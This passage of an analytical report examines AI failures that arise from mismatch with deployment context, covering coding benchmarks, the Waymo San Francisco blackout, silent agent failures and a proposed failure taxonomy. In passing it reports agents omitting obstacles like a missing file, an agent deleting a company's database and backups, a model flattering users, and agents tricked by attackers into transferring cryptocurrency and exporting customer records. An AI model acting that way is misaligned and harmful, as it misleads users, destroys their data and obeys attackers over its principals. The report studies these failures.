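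The main reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that AI shortens from 10 hours to 9 each, and two that it shortens from 20 hours to 2 each. All ten tasks take 120 hours without AI and 76 with it, a saving of 37%. If the programmer keeps the last two out of the trial, the researchers find a saving of only 10%.

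The slowdown in the first trial is therefore weak evidence about current tools, though a context mismatch may have caused it at the time. A programmer who has spent five years on a project knows its unwritten rules and has to fix the work of a model that doesn't know them. The trial did not isolate this cause, but some coding benchmarks now test for it.

Most coding benchmarks run the model's code and check whether it works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would merge the change, or accept it into the project's code. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and grading rules. Lu and colleagues also cite METR experiments in which models that scored well on older benchmarks often produced changes that maintainers would not have accepted.

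One of their tasks is to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would have passed a test that only ran it. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the message would be split between two places.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives models short coding requests and requires them to work out the rest from the project. It contrasts this approach with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. That task's longer instructions list what the program must handle, what it can ignore and how much faster it has to run. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, considers models very good at following such detailed instructions. The best model at FrontierCode's October launch, Claude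 Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores can understate the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero, but one that meets them all can still lose points for lesser faults such as poor style. If acceptable changes earn 80% of the points on average, a score of 45.5% means that about 57% of changes were acceptable.

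Some of the failures on FrontierCode are also ordinary defects. If a model fixes a bug in one place but misses it in another, the result is wrong in any project. A change that works but breaks a project's conventions is closer to a context mismatch, because it might be acceptable in a different project. The overall score doesn't separate these two kinds of failure.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

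On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and then it waits for the reply.

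According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, traffic lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Around 3 p.m., Waymo started calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. Around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed, which left some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

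Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of the company's cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help, though some were due to ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. This is consistent with a report by the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to count stops, which averaged about two per car.

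The delays also affected emergency services. According to SFCTA, robotaxis held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to tell the city how many it has for each car. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a system like this can work well for years and then fail within an hour:

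| | Normal day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on the road | 829 | 829 |
| Share needing help at any moment | 1% | 10% |
| Cars needing help at once | about 8 | about 83 |
| Remote workers on duty | 20 | 20 |

On a normal day, cars need help at different times, so 20 workers are nearly always enough. In a blackout, many cars need help for the same reason at the same moment, and 20 workers can be too few. Testing one car at a dark traffic light wouldn't reveal the shortage, because a worker would answer it within seconds.

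Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). In the terms used for hospital equipment, the missing supporting condition was a remote worker with time to answer. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and that they worked in smaller outages. By December 2025 it had many more cars, so the mismatch came from the fleet's growth rather than from a move to a new setting.

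Stanford CIS, a university centre that studies technology law, points out that some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, so clearing a street could mean moving them in a particular order. That is hard if the company treats each car as a separate problem.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that cars with this information don't need to contact remote staff at each dark light. This is a good remedy for blackouts, but other conditions have stopped the cars since then:

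- **Holiday traffic.** Dozens of cars got stuck after the fireworks on 4 July, as ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes. Some ran out of power and needed towing.
- **Roadworks.** After trouble in freeway construction zones, Waymo took its cars off Bay Area freeways and updated their software. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported at the end of July that they were about to return. In November the state ordered them off California's freeways after more encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).
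- **Floods.** Robotaxis that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams during a storm in November, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service, as Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports. Before the next storm it agreed to stop in advance, according to St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*.

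Waymo's pause before the second storm is a simple case of predicting failure from context. The company could use the weather forecast to anticipate wet streets that it had no way to prevent.

News reports like these can't show how often the cars fail. Waymo told the city that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. The company has an interest in that comparison, but it illustrates how a system can be safer on most days and still cause serious trouble on a few. Human drivers were also stuck in the gridlock, but they didn't have to wait for a remote worker to reply.

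### Failures that nobody notices

AI agents can fail much less visibly than a robotaxi that blocks an intersection. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

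An omission like this resembles the Nigerian concentrators that blew plain air, because the user receives something that looks like the finished product. The missing file is a supporting condition that the agent may well be unable to replace, but the agent could still have told the user it was missing. Extra instructions helped, so the same model may report a problem in one product and omit it in another.

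The same thing can happen in a customer-service system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders before offering advice. When the order system limits the agent's requests, the agent gives generic advice instead. A customer who has never seen the personalized version has no reason to suspect a fault.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents and found that in 152 of them (22%), nobody noticed the error before it affected other people or later steps. For example, a coding agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went online with the flaw. The 22% figure may not show how common silent failures are in general.

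The incidents came from two public databases that rely on media reports. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records for the names of known agents, an "agentic" tag and a few keywords, then removed cases that didn't fit their definition. They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three quarters of the relevant ones. The procedure is careful, but it can't find incidents that never reached the databases.

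All 152 "undetected" failures were eventually discovered, since otherwise they couldn't have been recorded in a database. Wang and colleagues state that their counts don't show how common each failure is in use. In their data, errors went unnoticed in 25% of the incidents where a person was involved at every step, but in only 16% of those where the agent worked more independently. Conspicuous failures, such as an agent deleting a company's database, are more likely to be reported by journalists and recorded, so this difference doesn't mean that independent agents fail more openly.

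*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) silent. Bajaj selected the incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, news reports and similar sources. One category, failures of the evaluation process itself, is silent by definition, and without its five cases the share is 14 of 31 (45%). A second person labelled 20 incidents by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj every time, but nobody independently checked which incidents were silent. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software and not AI in the usual sense.

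Public records could easily understate the share of failures that are silent. If a company had 100 obvious failures and 100 silent ones, and the public learned of half the obvious ones but only a tenth of the silent ones, a database would contain 50 obvious failures and 10 silent ones. Silent failures would then make up 17% of the database, when their true share is 50%. Records can also overstate the share, because a silent failure may do more damage before anyone finds it and so attract more attention.

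Incident reports also often don't show why a system failed. Ezell and colleagues note that public reports usually leave out an agent's logs and written reasoning. A report that an agent gave a customer bad advice may therefore not show whether the model misunderstood the question or couldn't access the customer's records.

### Do more capable models remove the problem?

Better models remove some of the mismatch. FrontierCode 2.0 requires more thorough work than version 1.1, and the strongest models' scores fell least. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped 9 points, from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon dropped 21 and Kimi K3 dropped more than 26. All three had scored within about 10 points of each other on the older version. The new tasks are also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the ability to work out unwritten rules. Still, a project's code usually contains traces of those rules, and a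 better model can find them.

A better model can't use information that never reaches it. Suppose 100 people send a chatbot the same short message about a headache, and 10 of them have a dangerous symptom that they didn't mention. If the model tells everyone to stay at home, it is wrong for 10 people. If it sends everyone to hospital, it is wrong for 90. In general, if a share *q* of identical messages need one answer and the rest need another, any single reply is wrong at least this often:

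minimum error rate = the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*

The model can do better by asking the patients a question, because their replies will differ. That works only if they know the answer and give it. A more capable model may be much better at choosing the question, so part of the problem in Bean's study could shrink as models improve. People who misunderstand or ignore the advice will be harder to help.

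Conditions therefore differ in whether the system can detect them and whether it can do anything about them. The table below sorts some of the cases by these two criteria. The sorting is an interpretation, not a finding from the studies.

| Condition | Can the system detect it? | What can it do? |
|---|---|---|
| A project's unwritten coding rules | Usually, from the existing code | Follow them |
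| A symptom the patient left out | Only by asking | Adjust its advice if the patient answers |
| Dark traffic lights | Yes | Treat the intersection as a four-way stop |
| A missing file | Yes | Tell the user, who has to supply it |
| Too few remote workers for the whole fleet | Not from inside one car | Nothing, unless the company informs the car |
| A flooded street | Perhaps only on arrival | Stop or turn back |
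| No network connection at a clinic | No, if the model runs elsewhere | Nothing, because no request arrives |

A more capable model helps most with the first three rows. When a file is missing, honest reporting matters more than skill. In the last three rows, most of the remedy comes from the people who run the service.

These boundaries can move. Before the blackout, a Waymo car had no way to detect that a whole district had lost power, and now the company can send it that information. An agent with a budget and permission to spend it could perhaps order a missing part or book a technician. But giving a system more access also lets it do more damage. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted the main database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, using an access key issued for managing web addresses that also allowed deletion. A more careful model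 might have checked first, but a key limited to that task would have stopped any model.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues argue that better models alone may not prevent such failures. An agent's setup determines what a user can see, stop or undo. They studied only reported failures, so they can't tell how many others a better model prevented, but the PocketOS case supports their argument.

Better models can also create new dependencies. Programmers who joined a METR trial in 2025 were willing to do half their tasks without AI, but a year later many were not. As people stop practising the old way of working, the AI tool becomes a condition the work depends on, and an outage that would once have been a nuisance can stop the work altogether. A hospital that replaces its oxygen cylinders with concentrators takes a similar risk if it doesn't keep a few full cylinders for power cuts.

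## What taxonomy of AI failures does this evidence support?

A robotaxi waiting for a remote worker and an oxygen concentrator on the wrong mains supply both lack something they need from their surroundings. Seven classes cover most of the failures of this kind described so far. The classes are a synthesis of the equipment and AI evidence. No published study proposes them, and nobody has tested them.

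The classes apply only to context mismatches. They exclude defects that appear in every context, such as a model making the same arithmetic error in every clinic.

| Class | What is wrong | Equipment case | AI case | Could a shift benchmark detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tolerance** | Inputs or operating conditions are outside the range the system can handle | Concentrators on 50 Hz power in Banjul | Eye photographs taken in poor light in Thailand | Yes, if the test data include unusable inputs |
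| **Infrastructure** | A shared service, such as power or internet access, is missing or interrupted | Concentrators that stop in a power cut | Slow image uploads in Thailand | Only if somebody simulates the outages |
| **Upkeep** | Supplies, parts, maintenance or updates have run out | Donated eye equipment without its accessories | An agent that relies on an outside service whose interface has changed | Rarely, because it usually tests a system once |
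| **Skill** | Nobody has set the system up properly or knows how to use it | A blood analyser that laboratory staff can't operate | Police using face recognition on its default setting | No, because the testers set it up |
| **Routine** | The system conflicts with how people work, what rewards them or who pays | Congolese clinic staff who leave donated equipment for another office to repair | Nairobi clinicians clicking past alerts | No |
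| **Need** | The system works but solves the wrong problem | Advanced eye scanners that were not a priority | A sepsis alarm no better than chance until doctors suspected sepsis | Only after somebody has defined the need |
| **Recovery** | Nobody at the site can notice the failure or put it right | Nigerian concentrators that blew plain air | Benefit cuts that appeal staff felt unable to question | No, because the testers already have the right answers |

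A failure's class depends on which condition would have let the system do its job if somebody had supplied it and changed nothing else. This test doesn't always have one answer, but it keeps attention on the remedy.

### Telling the classes apart

**Tolerance or infrastructure?** The wrong voltage at the socket is a tolerance problem, and no voltage is an infrastructure problem. *Providing oxygen to children in hospitals*, a review of oxygen projects, describes a hospital in Sierra Leone where the power went out for weeks in a row. The staff had completed emergency training the year before, and the remedy was solar panels and batteries.

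The same distinction applies to AI. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes police in Las Vegas who used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face-recognition searches, so the system received bad input. It also describes a poorer neighbourhood of Columbus, Ohio, where residents had no data plan, Wi-Fi or bank account, so they could not use the city's new transport apps and the system received no input from them.

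An infrastructure failure usually ends without anyone touching the system once the shared service comes back, whereas an upkeep failure lasts until somebody buys, replaces or updates something. In *Ophthalmic equipment survey 2010*, one respondent had received three donated machines of the same type, but only one worked, because they needed accessories that the recipient had to buy.

The AI evidence on upkeep is thinner. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classifies 1,196 failures that developers recorded on GitHub. The largest type, with 315 cases, is the failure of an outside tool or service. It includes services that were down, which is an infrastructure problem, and services that had changed, which is an upkeep problem if nobody updated the connection, so the count can't show how common either problem is.

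A tight budget can also degrade an AI system without stopping it. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, describes companies that cut computing costs by switching to a weaker model or shortening the text it receives. Quality then falls without triggering an alert, and users tend to notice before the monitoring system detects it.

A failure is one of skill rather than upkeep if an experienced visitor can get the system running with nothing new except instructions. In *A framework for the management of donated medical devices*, a Ghanaian laboratory technician describes a donated chemistry analyser that stood idle because nobody knew how to operate it. The laboratory could clearly have used it, since it had more capacity than the analyser in use, although the technician called it a white elephant, which suggests that nobody needed it.

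Amazon's face-recognition product is a similar AI case. As Raji and colleagues recount, the American Civil Liberties Union ran it on its default setting, and it falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots in a database. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. Its own marketing had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it did not know it had to change the default.

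Some equipment belongs in both classes, such as the donated laboratory machines in Ethiopia that, according to Woldeyohanins and colleagues, sat uninstalled and had no spare parts. If such a machine were installed, the lack of spare parts would be the next problem.

A failure is a skill problem if people can't do the task even in a quiet room, and a routine problem if they can do it in a demonstration but don't on a working day. Clinicians in Nairobi knew how to read an alert, but some wrote their notes after the patient had left. The coaching that followed was partly meant to change when they wrote their notes, so it wasn't only training.

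*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) reports more broadly that hospital AI with 90–95% accuracy in controlled tests often failed to deliver a promised 40% cut in workload because it fitted poorly into existing routines. This claim summarizes other work, so it is weaker evidence than the Nairobi trials.

If a site would benefit from a system once everyone used it exactly as its makers intended, the obstacle is routine. Otherwise, somebody misjudged the site's need. A perfectly operated retinal scanner may do little for an eye clinic that has more urgent needs. The sepsis alarm is less clear-cut, since it also ranked patients less accurately in Michigan than its developer had reported. But even a doctor who answered every alert would have gained little from being told what they already suspected.

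Need is easier to judge if somebody has written it down. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework based on work with Swedish companies and public agencies, recommends starting with a "value hypothesis" that states the intended benefit and which early measurements would support it. It adds that a team can confirm the benefit only once people are using the system in their real work.

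**Recovery** seldom explains how a failure starts, but it explains why one lasts. It therefore works best as a second label, alongside the class for the original cause, though sometimes it is the only label that fits. In Idaho, a formula built on faulty data cut people's disability assistance. That was a defect, but Raji and colleagues quote an account of appeal staff who thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result. In Michigan, a state system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. One of them went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him.

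### Visibility, timing and duration

Two failures in the same class can need very different responses, so it helps to record three more things about each one. The first two are whether people notice the failure and how quickly it develops:

| | Comes at once | Comes gradually |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | Oxygen stops in a power cut | An unserviced X-ray machine breaks down more and more often |
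| **Silent** | A model misreads a local abbreviation | A concentrator's output slowly turns into plain air |

People can see a failure and still be unable to prevent the harm. Graham and colleagues quote a doctor in Sierra Leone who said that the generator sometimes took five minutes to start after a power cut, and that patients on oxygen concentrators had died in that time. AI agents can also act too fast for anyone to stop them. In 60 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to intervene, and in 54 of those 60 the agent was working largely on its own.

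It also matters who notices. The people in Idaho who lost assistance knew immediately, but they couldn't see the formula or correct it.

The third attribute is whether a condition makes failures more frequent or makes them last longer. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend measuring the time to detect a failure separately from the time to repair it. That adds one term to the handpump formula, in which *M* is the average number of days between failures and *R* the days each repair takes. If people take *D* days to notice a failure:

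share of time failing = (D + R) / (M + D + R)

If a system runs for 180 days between failures and takes two days to repair, it is down about 1% of the time when its failures are obvious. If people take 60 days to notice a failure, it is down 26% of the time. Halving the time to notice would reduce that to 15%, while cutting repairs from two days to one would barely change it. A hospital with a silent failure therefore gains more from a cheap way of checking the output than from a faster technician.

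Tolerance and infrastructure problems mostly affect how often a system fails, while recovery problems mostly affect how long each failure lasts. Upkeep problems can affect both, because missing maintenance causes breakdowns and missing parts prolong them.

### Two cases with several causes

The people Howie and colleagues interviewed in Banjul blamed the concentrators, the hospital's limited capacity and the way donations worked. All three contributed, but changing one condition at a time points to tolerance as the main class of failure. The concentrators would probably have run, at least for a while, if the same staff had had 60 Hz power at the right voltage. A skilled engineer could not have kept them running on the existing power supply unless the hospital had also bought equipment to convert the frequency.

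The second label is recovery, because nobody at the hospital could diagnose the fault. One interviewee said of broken machines sent to the maintenance department, "that's where they'll die". The hospital later set up a committee to review donations and gained a biomedical engineer through a British charity. These were sensible steps, but they couldn't make the stored machines run on Gambian power. The failure was visible and immediate. It was also frequent, since each unit stopped every half hour, and long, since the units then stayed in storage for years.

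This case also shows that the class of a failure isn't enough to identify its remedy. The person who suspected the Gambian heat and the engineer who found the wrong frequency would both have chosen the tolerance class, but they would have proposed different remedies. A useful record therefore has to name the condition as well as the class.

The Thai eye-screening system is harder to classify because no single change would have solved its problems. Better light would have reduced the number of rejected photographs and a faster connection would have sped up the uploads, but neither would have done both. Sending rejected images to a specialist spared patients a journey but solved neither problem. The case is best treated as three failures, in tolerance, infrastructure and routine.

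Li and colleagues similarly split 467 GitHub problem reports and code changes into 1,196 separate failures before classifying any of them. The totals then depend on how finely people split the cases, so the count in each class means little without a rule for splitting.

### Where the analogy with equipment is weakest

Software differs from a concentrator in at least five ways that matter here. Tolerance changes the most, and infrastructure changes the least.

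**Developers can update software remotely.** Fewer failures therefore belong in the tolerance class, because one correction can fix a misread abbreviation in every clinic without anyone shipping a part. Remote updates also remove some upkeep problems. But a clinic without a connection can't receive them, and they won't give a nurse more time or make an unnecessary system useful. Infrastructure, routine and need therefore remain classes of failure, as does skill when someone has to learn the new version.

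Updates can also create a mismatch where there was none, since an AI model, unlike a ward's concentrator, can change overnight. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which thought several changes that seemed beneficial separately might have caused the problem together. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update as a repair, and they warn that evidence of reliability is no longer valid when the model, its data or its tools change.

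A hospital short of concentrators has to find more machines, but a second copy of a program costs almost nothing. Each new site still needs its own power, connection and trained staff, so infrastructure and skill remain categories of failure for AI. Upkeep also remains in part, because running the copies costs money. Cheap copying may even make misjudged needs more common, because it removes the shipping bill that gives a donor of machines some reason to ask whether anybody wants them.

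**One model can serve many places.** The strongest argument against applying the tolerance class to AI is that a language model can answer questions from a Nairobi clinic and a New York law firm on the same day, whereas a 60 Hz motor suits one kind of power supply. The argument is weaker for systems that need local settings, such as TB software. The other six classes still apply to AI, since they concern the site and its people more than the model's range.

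**One error can occur everywhere at once.** Suppose 100 clinics each have a 1% chance of a failed system on any day. If the failures are independent, about one clinic is down on a typical day, and the chance of ten or more being down is less than one in a million. If the clinics share a model that causes all the failures, they might have 99 good days and then lose all 100 systems on the same day. The average failure rate is the same, but on that day neighbouring clinics can't help each other.

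A backup based on the same model has the same weakness. Two independent systems that each fail 1% of the time would fail together once in 10,000 occasions, but two copies with identical faults would do so once in 100. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together.

Pan's team also analysed how often self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California between 2017 and 2019. After allowing for mileage and a steady trend, Cruise's and Zoox's monthly counts varied about as much as independent events would. Waymo's varied about twice as much, and Pony AI's about three times as much. Shared software could cause this clustering, but so could a change of route or a month of bad weather.

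Hardware can also have shared failures, as the donated concentrators in Banjul showed. All seven classes still apply to software, but tolerance problems and bad updates can spread much faster there, while skill or routine problems tend to stay local. A developer who sees records from many sites may also find a silent error that no single clinic could, and one good report can then lead to a repair for every site.

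Because models can adapt, some tolerance and skill problems will shrink as models improve, but infrastructure, upkeep and need problems will remain. Routine and recovery problems will remain in part, because a model may learn to interrupt less often or report its own errors, but somebody still has to respond.

Adaptation also creates a kind of failure that doesn't appear in the equipment evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a version of Claude that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers persuaded it to cut prices to zero and give away stock until the business went broke. Wang and colleagues count 56 incidents in which a system's behaviour drifted from its intended role or from what users wanted.

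### How the classes compare with existing taxonomies

The closest precedent is a taxonomy by Raji and colleagues. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, using a public list of over 800 controversies about AI and other automated systems. They sorted these cases into ten types, in four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a system can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced their table in its discussion of malfunctions.

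They deliberately set aside "infrastructural or environmental" failures. That was reasonable, because they wanted to show that many AI products didn't work, but it left out much of what makes a concentrator stop working. Their types for changed conditions and unplanned uses overlap with tolerance and skill, but none clearly corresponds to infrastructure or upkeep.

Pan and colleagues adapt **failure-mode analysis**, in which engineers list each way a system can fail, along with its causes, signs and possible controls. They sort AI failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network or governance around it. These levels help engineers more with failures inside a system than the seven classes do. But the component level can include both a slow connection and a missing software update, which a clinic would fix differently.

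Vinay lists 15 ways that systems built on language models fail. Only one involves an unfamiliar kind of input, the problem that shift benchmarks mainly study. Others include broken tools, conflicts with business rules and cuts to save money. The list shows how many of these failures start outside the model, but it can't show which are common.

Li's team provides some numbers. They compared the GitHub failures with 397 that they extracted from research papers:

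| Share of failures | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tool or service failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Badly formatted input | 0% | 5.4% |
| Model failed to generalize | 4.3% | 0.1% |

Of the GitHub failures, 47.5% were attributed mainly to something outside the agent. This only partly supports the idea that researchers pay too little attention to an agent's surroundings, because programmers use GitHub to report visible failures. GitHub reports may therefore miss cases where a model misjudges unfamiliar patients without anyone noticing, or where a nurse has no time to read the output.

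Other evidence suggests that ordinary faults are more common than mismatch. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines 125 failures caused by "skills", which are reusable instructions that an agent loads for a task. Faults in carrying out the task account for 86 of them (68.8%), and files in the wrong place for another 24. Only 13 involved a mismatch with the software environment, and in two the skill did not suit the task. Even if all 15 count as context mismatches, they make up 12% of the total, so the seven classes can't explain most of these failures.

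Wang's taxonomy is the closest to the recovery class. Its 12 types concern what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails. All 12 occurred both when people took part in each step and when the agent worked more independently. Its emphasis on an agent's setup fits context mismatch well. But it only covers interactions between a person and an agent, so it would not include a clinic that can't connect to the agent.

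The general idea of checking the setting also appears in earlier work. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) proposes a way to assess whether a public institution is ready for an AI system. It draws on Heeks's design-reality gap and on warnings by Selbst and colleagues against moving systems between settings without rebuilding the support around them.

The equipment studies add detail about physical and financial conditions that AI taxonomies tend to treat briefly. They also offer better ways to count failures, such as testing every machine at a hospital, as researchers did with the Nigerian concentrators. Incident databases can't give a failure rate, so Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to identify causes.

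Deliberate attacks need a separate class because the equipment evidence has nothing comparable. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who got a trading agent to transfer about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, and a financial firm's agent that somebody tricked into exporting 45,000 customer records. Treating a malicious message as an input outside the system's tolerance would be misleading because an attacker, unlike a power supply, will look for a way around each defence. Harm from emotional dependence on a chatbot and agents that exceed their permissions also need separate classes, since neither has a good parallel in the equipment evidence.

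### Would two people choose the same class?

If two people read the same case and choose different classes, the taxonomy isn't much use. The standard check is to have them classify the same cases independently and calculate **Cohen's kappa**, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two coders agree on 70% of cases. If each uses all seven classes equally often, they would agree on 14% by chance, and kappa is 0.65. If each instead puts 80% of cases in the tolerance class and spreads the rest evenly over the other six, chance agreement rises to 65% and kappa falls to about 0.15. Because 70% agreement can be respectable or poor depending on how cases are distributed across classes, a test needs a varied set of cases, with enough from each class.

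Similar projects suggest that raters would often disagree at first. Li's team got a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, largely because the boundaries between types were unclear. After the team rewrote the rules, two people reached 0.65 on failure type for 150 GitHub cases and 0.72 for 80 cases from papers. Wang's team revised its definitions more than 16 times and then got between 0.74 and 0.93 for its failure types on 139 incidents.

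It would also help to use Li's rule that coders choose the earliest point at which the evidence shows something went wrong, even if the user noticed a later symptom. For the Banjul concentrators, coders would choose the mains supply rather than the broken machines in the storeroom.

A fair test of the seven classes would set the coding rules in advance and apply them to cases that weren't used to write them. It should include both equipment and AI cases, with at least one coder who knows each field. Coders would also need descriptions of the site, which public AI incident reports often lack. If they had to mark half the AI cases "cannot tell", that might reflect missing information in the reports more than flaws in the classes.

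The most useful result would be a table showing which classes people confuse. They are likely to confuse upkeep and skill, because a machine without parts often has no trained user either. If better rules didn't help, the two should probably be merged, unless their remedies differ enough to keep them separate.

High agreement wouldn't prove the coders were right, since two people could read the same mistaken account of Gambian heat and both choose tolerance. A stronger check would be to supply the condition they identified as missing and see whether the system starts working.

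## How can an AI system be tested for these failures before deployment?

The seven steps below are meant to find missing conditions before anyone relies on the system. Waiting for a failure to reveal them is slow, and in a clinic it can be dangerous. The steps draw on practices from equipment donation, automated driving and hospital AI. The combination is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole, and the evidence for the separate steps is uneven.

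This section uses one invented example throughout. A charity wants to install a triage assistant in a rural clinic that sees 40 patients a day and is 90 minutes by road from the nearest hospital. A nurse types the patient's symptoms and measurements into a tablet. A language model on a distant server then advises her whether to treat the patient at the clinic, refer them within a week or send them to hospital that day.

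### Step 1: List what the design assumes

Equipment donors have guidance on this. In *Making It Work*, a 2013 toolkit from the Tropical Health and Education Trust (THET), Mullally divides a donation into seven stages, starting with deciding whether to donate at all. The toolkit's appendices cover WHO's criteria for a suitable donation and include a form for assessing the donation afterwards. Mullally ran biomedical engineering for the Medical Research Council in the Gambia from 2008 to 2011, while its battery-backed concentrators were in service.

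No study seems to have compared donations that followed such guidance with donations that ignored it. The guidance also has to reach the donor, which didn't happen in Banjul.

Some AI developers make a good start by listing gaps themselves. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a tablet. The first gap it lists to close before field use is the lack of any study with the nurse-midwives the assistant is meant for. The system works in English, but the setting is Swahili-speaking. Running the model on the tablet removes the assumption of a working connection but adds several about the tablet. All the timings come from one flagship tablet, though clinics would probably use cheaper and slower ones, and the developers had not measured battery drain or overheating over a ward shift.

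Testers can also look for unwritten assumptions in the benchmark that a model did well on. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks supply complete histories compiled by experts, and that the actors who play patients disclose everything. Anyone who chooses a triage assistant for its benchmark score is therefore assuming that the nurse will have time to take a full history and that the patient will be able to give one.

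For the rural clinic, the charity writes down what the design assumes in each of the seven classes of mismatch, from tolerance to recovery.

### Step 2: Measure the site instead of asking about it

Asking staff usually reveals that a problem exists but not how big it is. In *Development and Evaluation of an AI-Driven Telemedicine System for Prenatal Healthcare* (2025), all eight rural midwives in Guatemala could record ultrasound images alone after training, but several mentioned unreliable electricity or internet access. The length of the outages matters too, because a one-minute outage needs a different remedy from one that lasts all afternoon.

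At the rural clinic, the charity measures each assumption over 28 days:

| Assumption | Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet stays charged | A logger on the socket | Power failed on 9 days, once for 6 hours |
| Advice arrives within 10 seconds | An automatic test request every 5 minutes | 88% arrived in time |
| The nurse records blood oxygen | A count in 200 patient records | 80 records had a reading |
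| The nurse types during the visit | An observer at 50 visits | She wrote 20 of the notes afterwards |
| Patients can reach hospital the same day | The ambulance log | An ambulance was available on 17 days |

Ambulance availability, shown in the last row, may matter more than anything the model does. Advice to send a patient to hospital today is of little use on the 11 days without an ambulance, and a charity that saw this might sensibly pay for transport instead of software. The measurements cover only 28 dry days, so they don't show what happens in the rainy season.

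These results let the charity write down where and when staff may use the assistant. Makers of automated vehicles call this the **operational design domain**, the conditions a driving system is built to handle, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. Outside those conditions, the car should stop or hand over control. The clinic's version might require a blood-oxygen reading and a reply within ten seconds. If either is missing, the nurse follows the paper guidelines.

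The driving version mainly covers the road and the weather, so it could easily omit a condition like Waymo's supply of remote workers. Pan and colleagues use a broader "operational envelope" that also covers the intended users and the outside tools an AI system relies on. They argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a stated envelope and documented evidence. Waymo's decision to pause before a storm shows how a company can act on such a limit. There seem to be no figures on how many failures these limits prevent.

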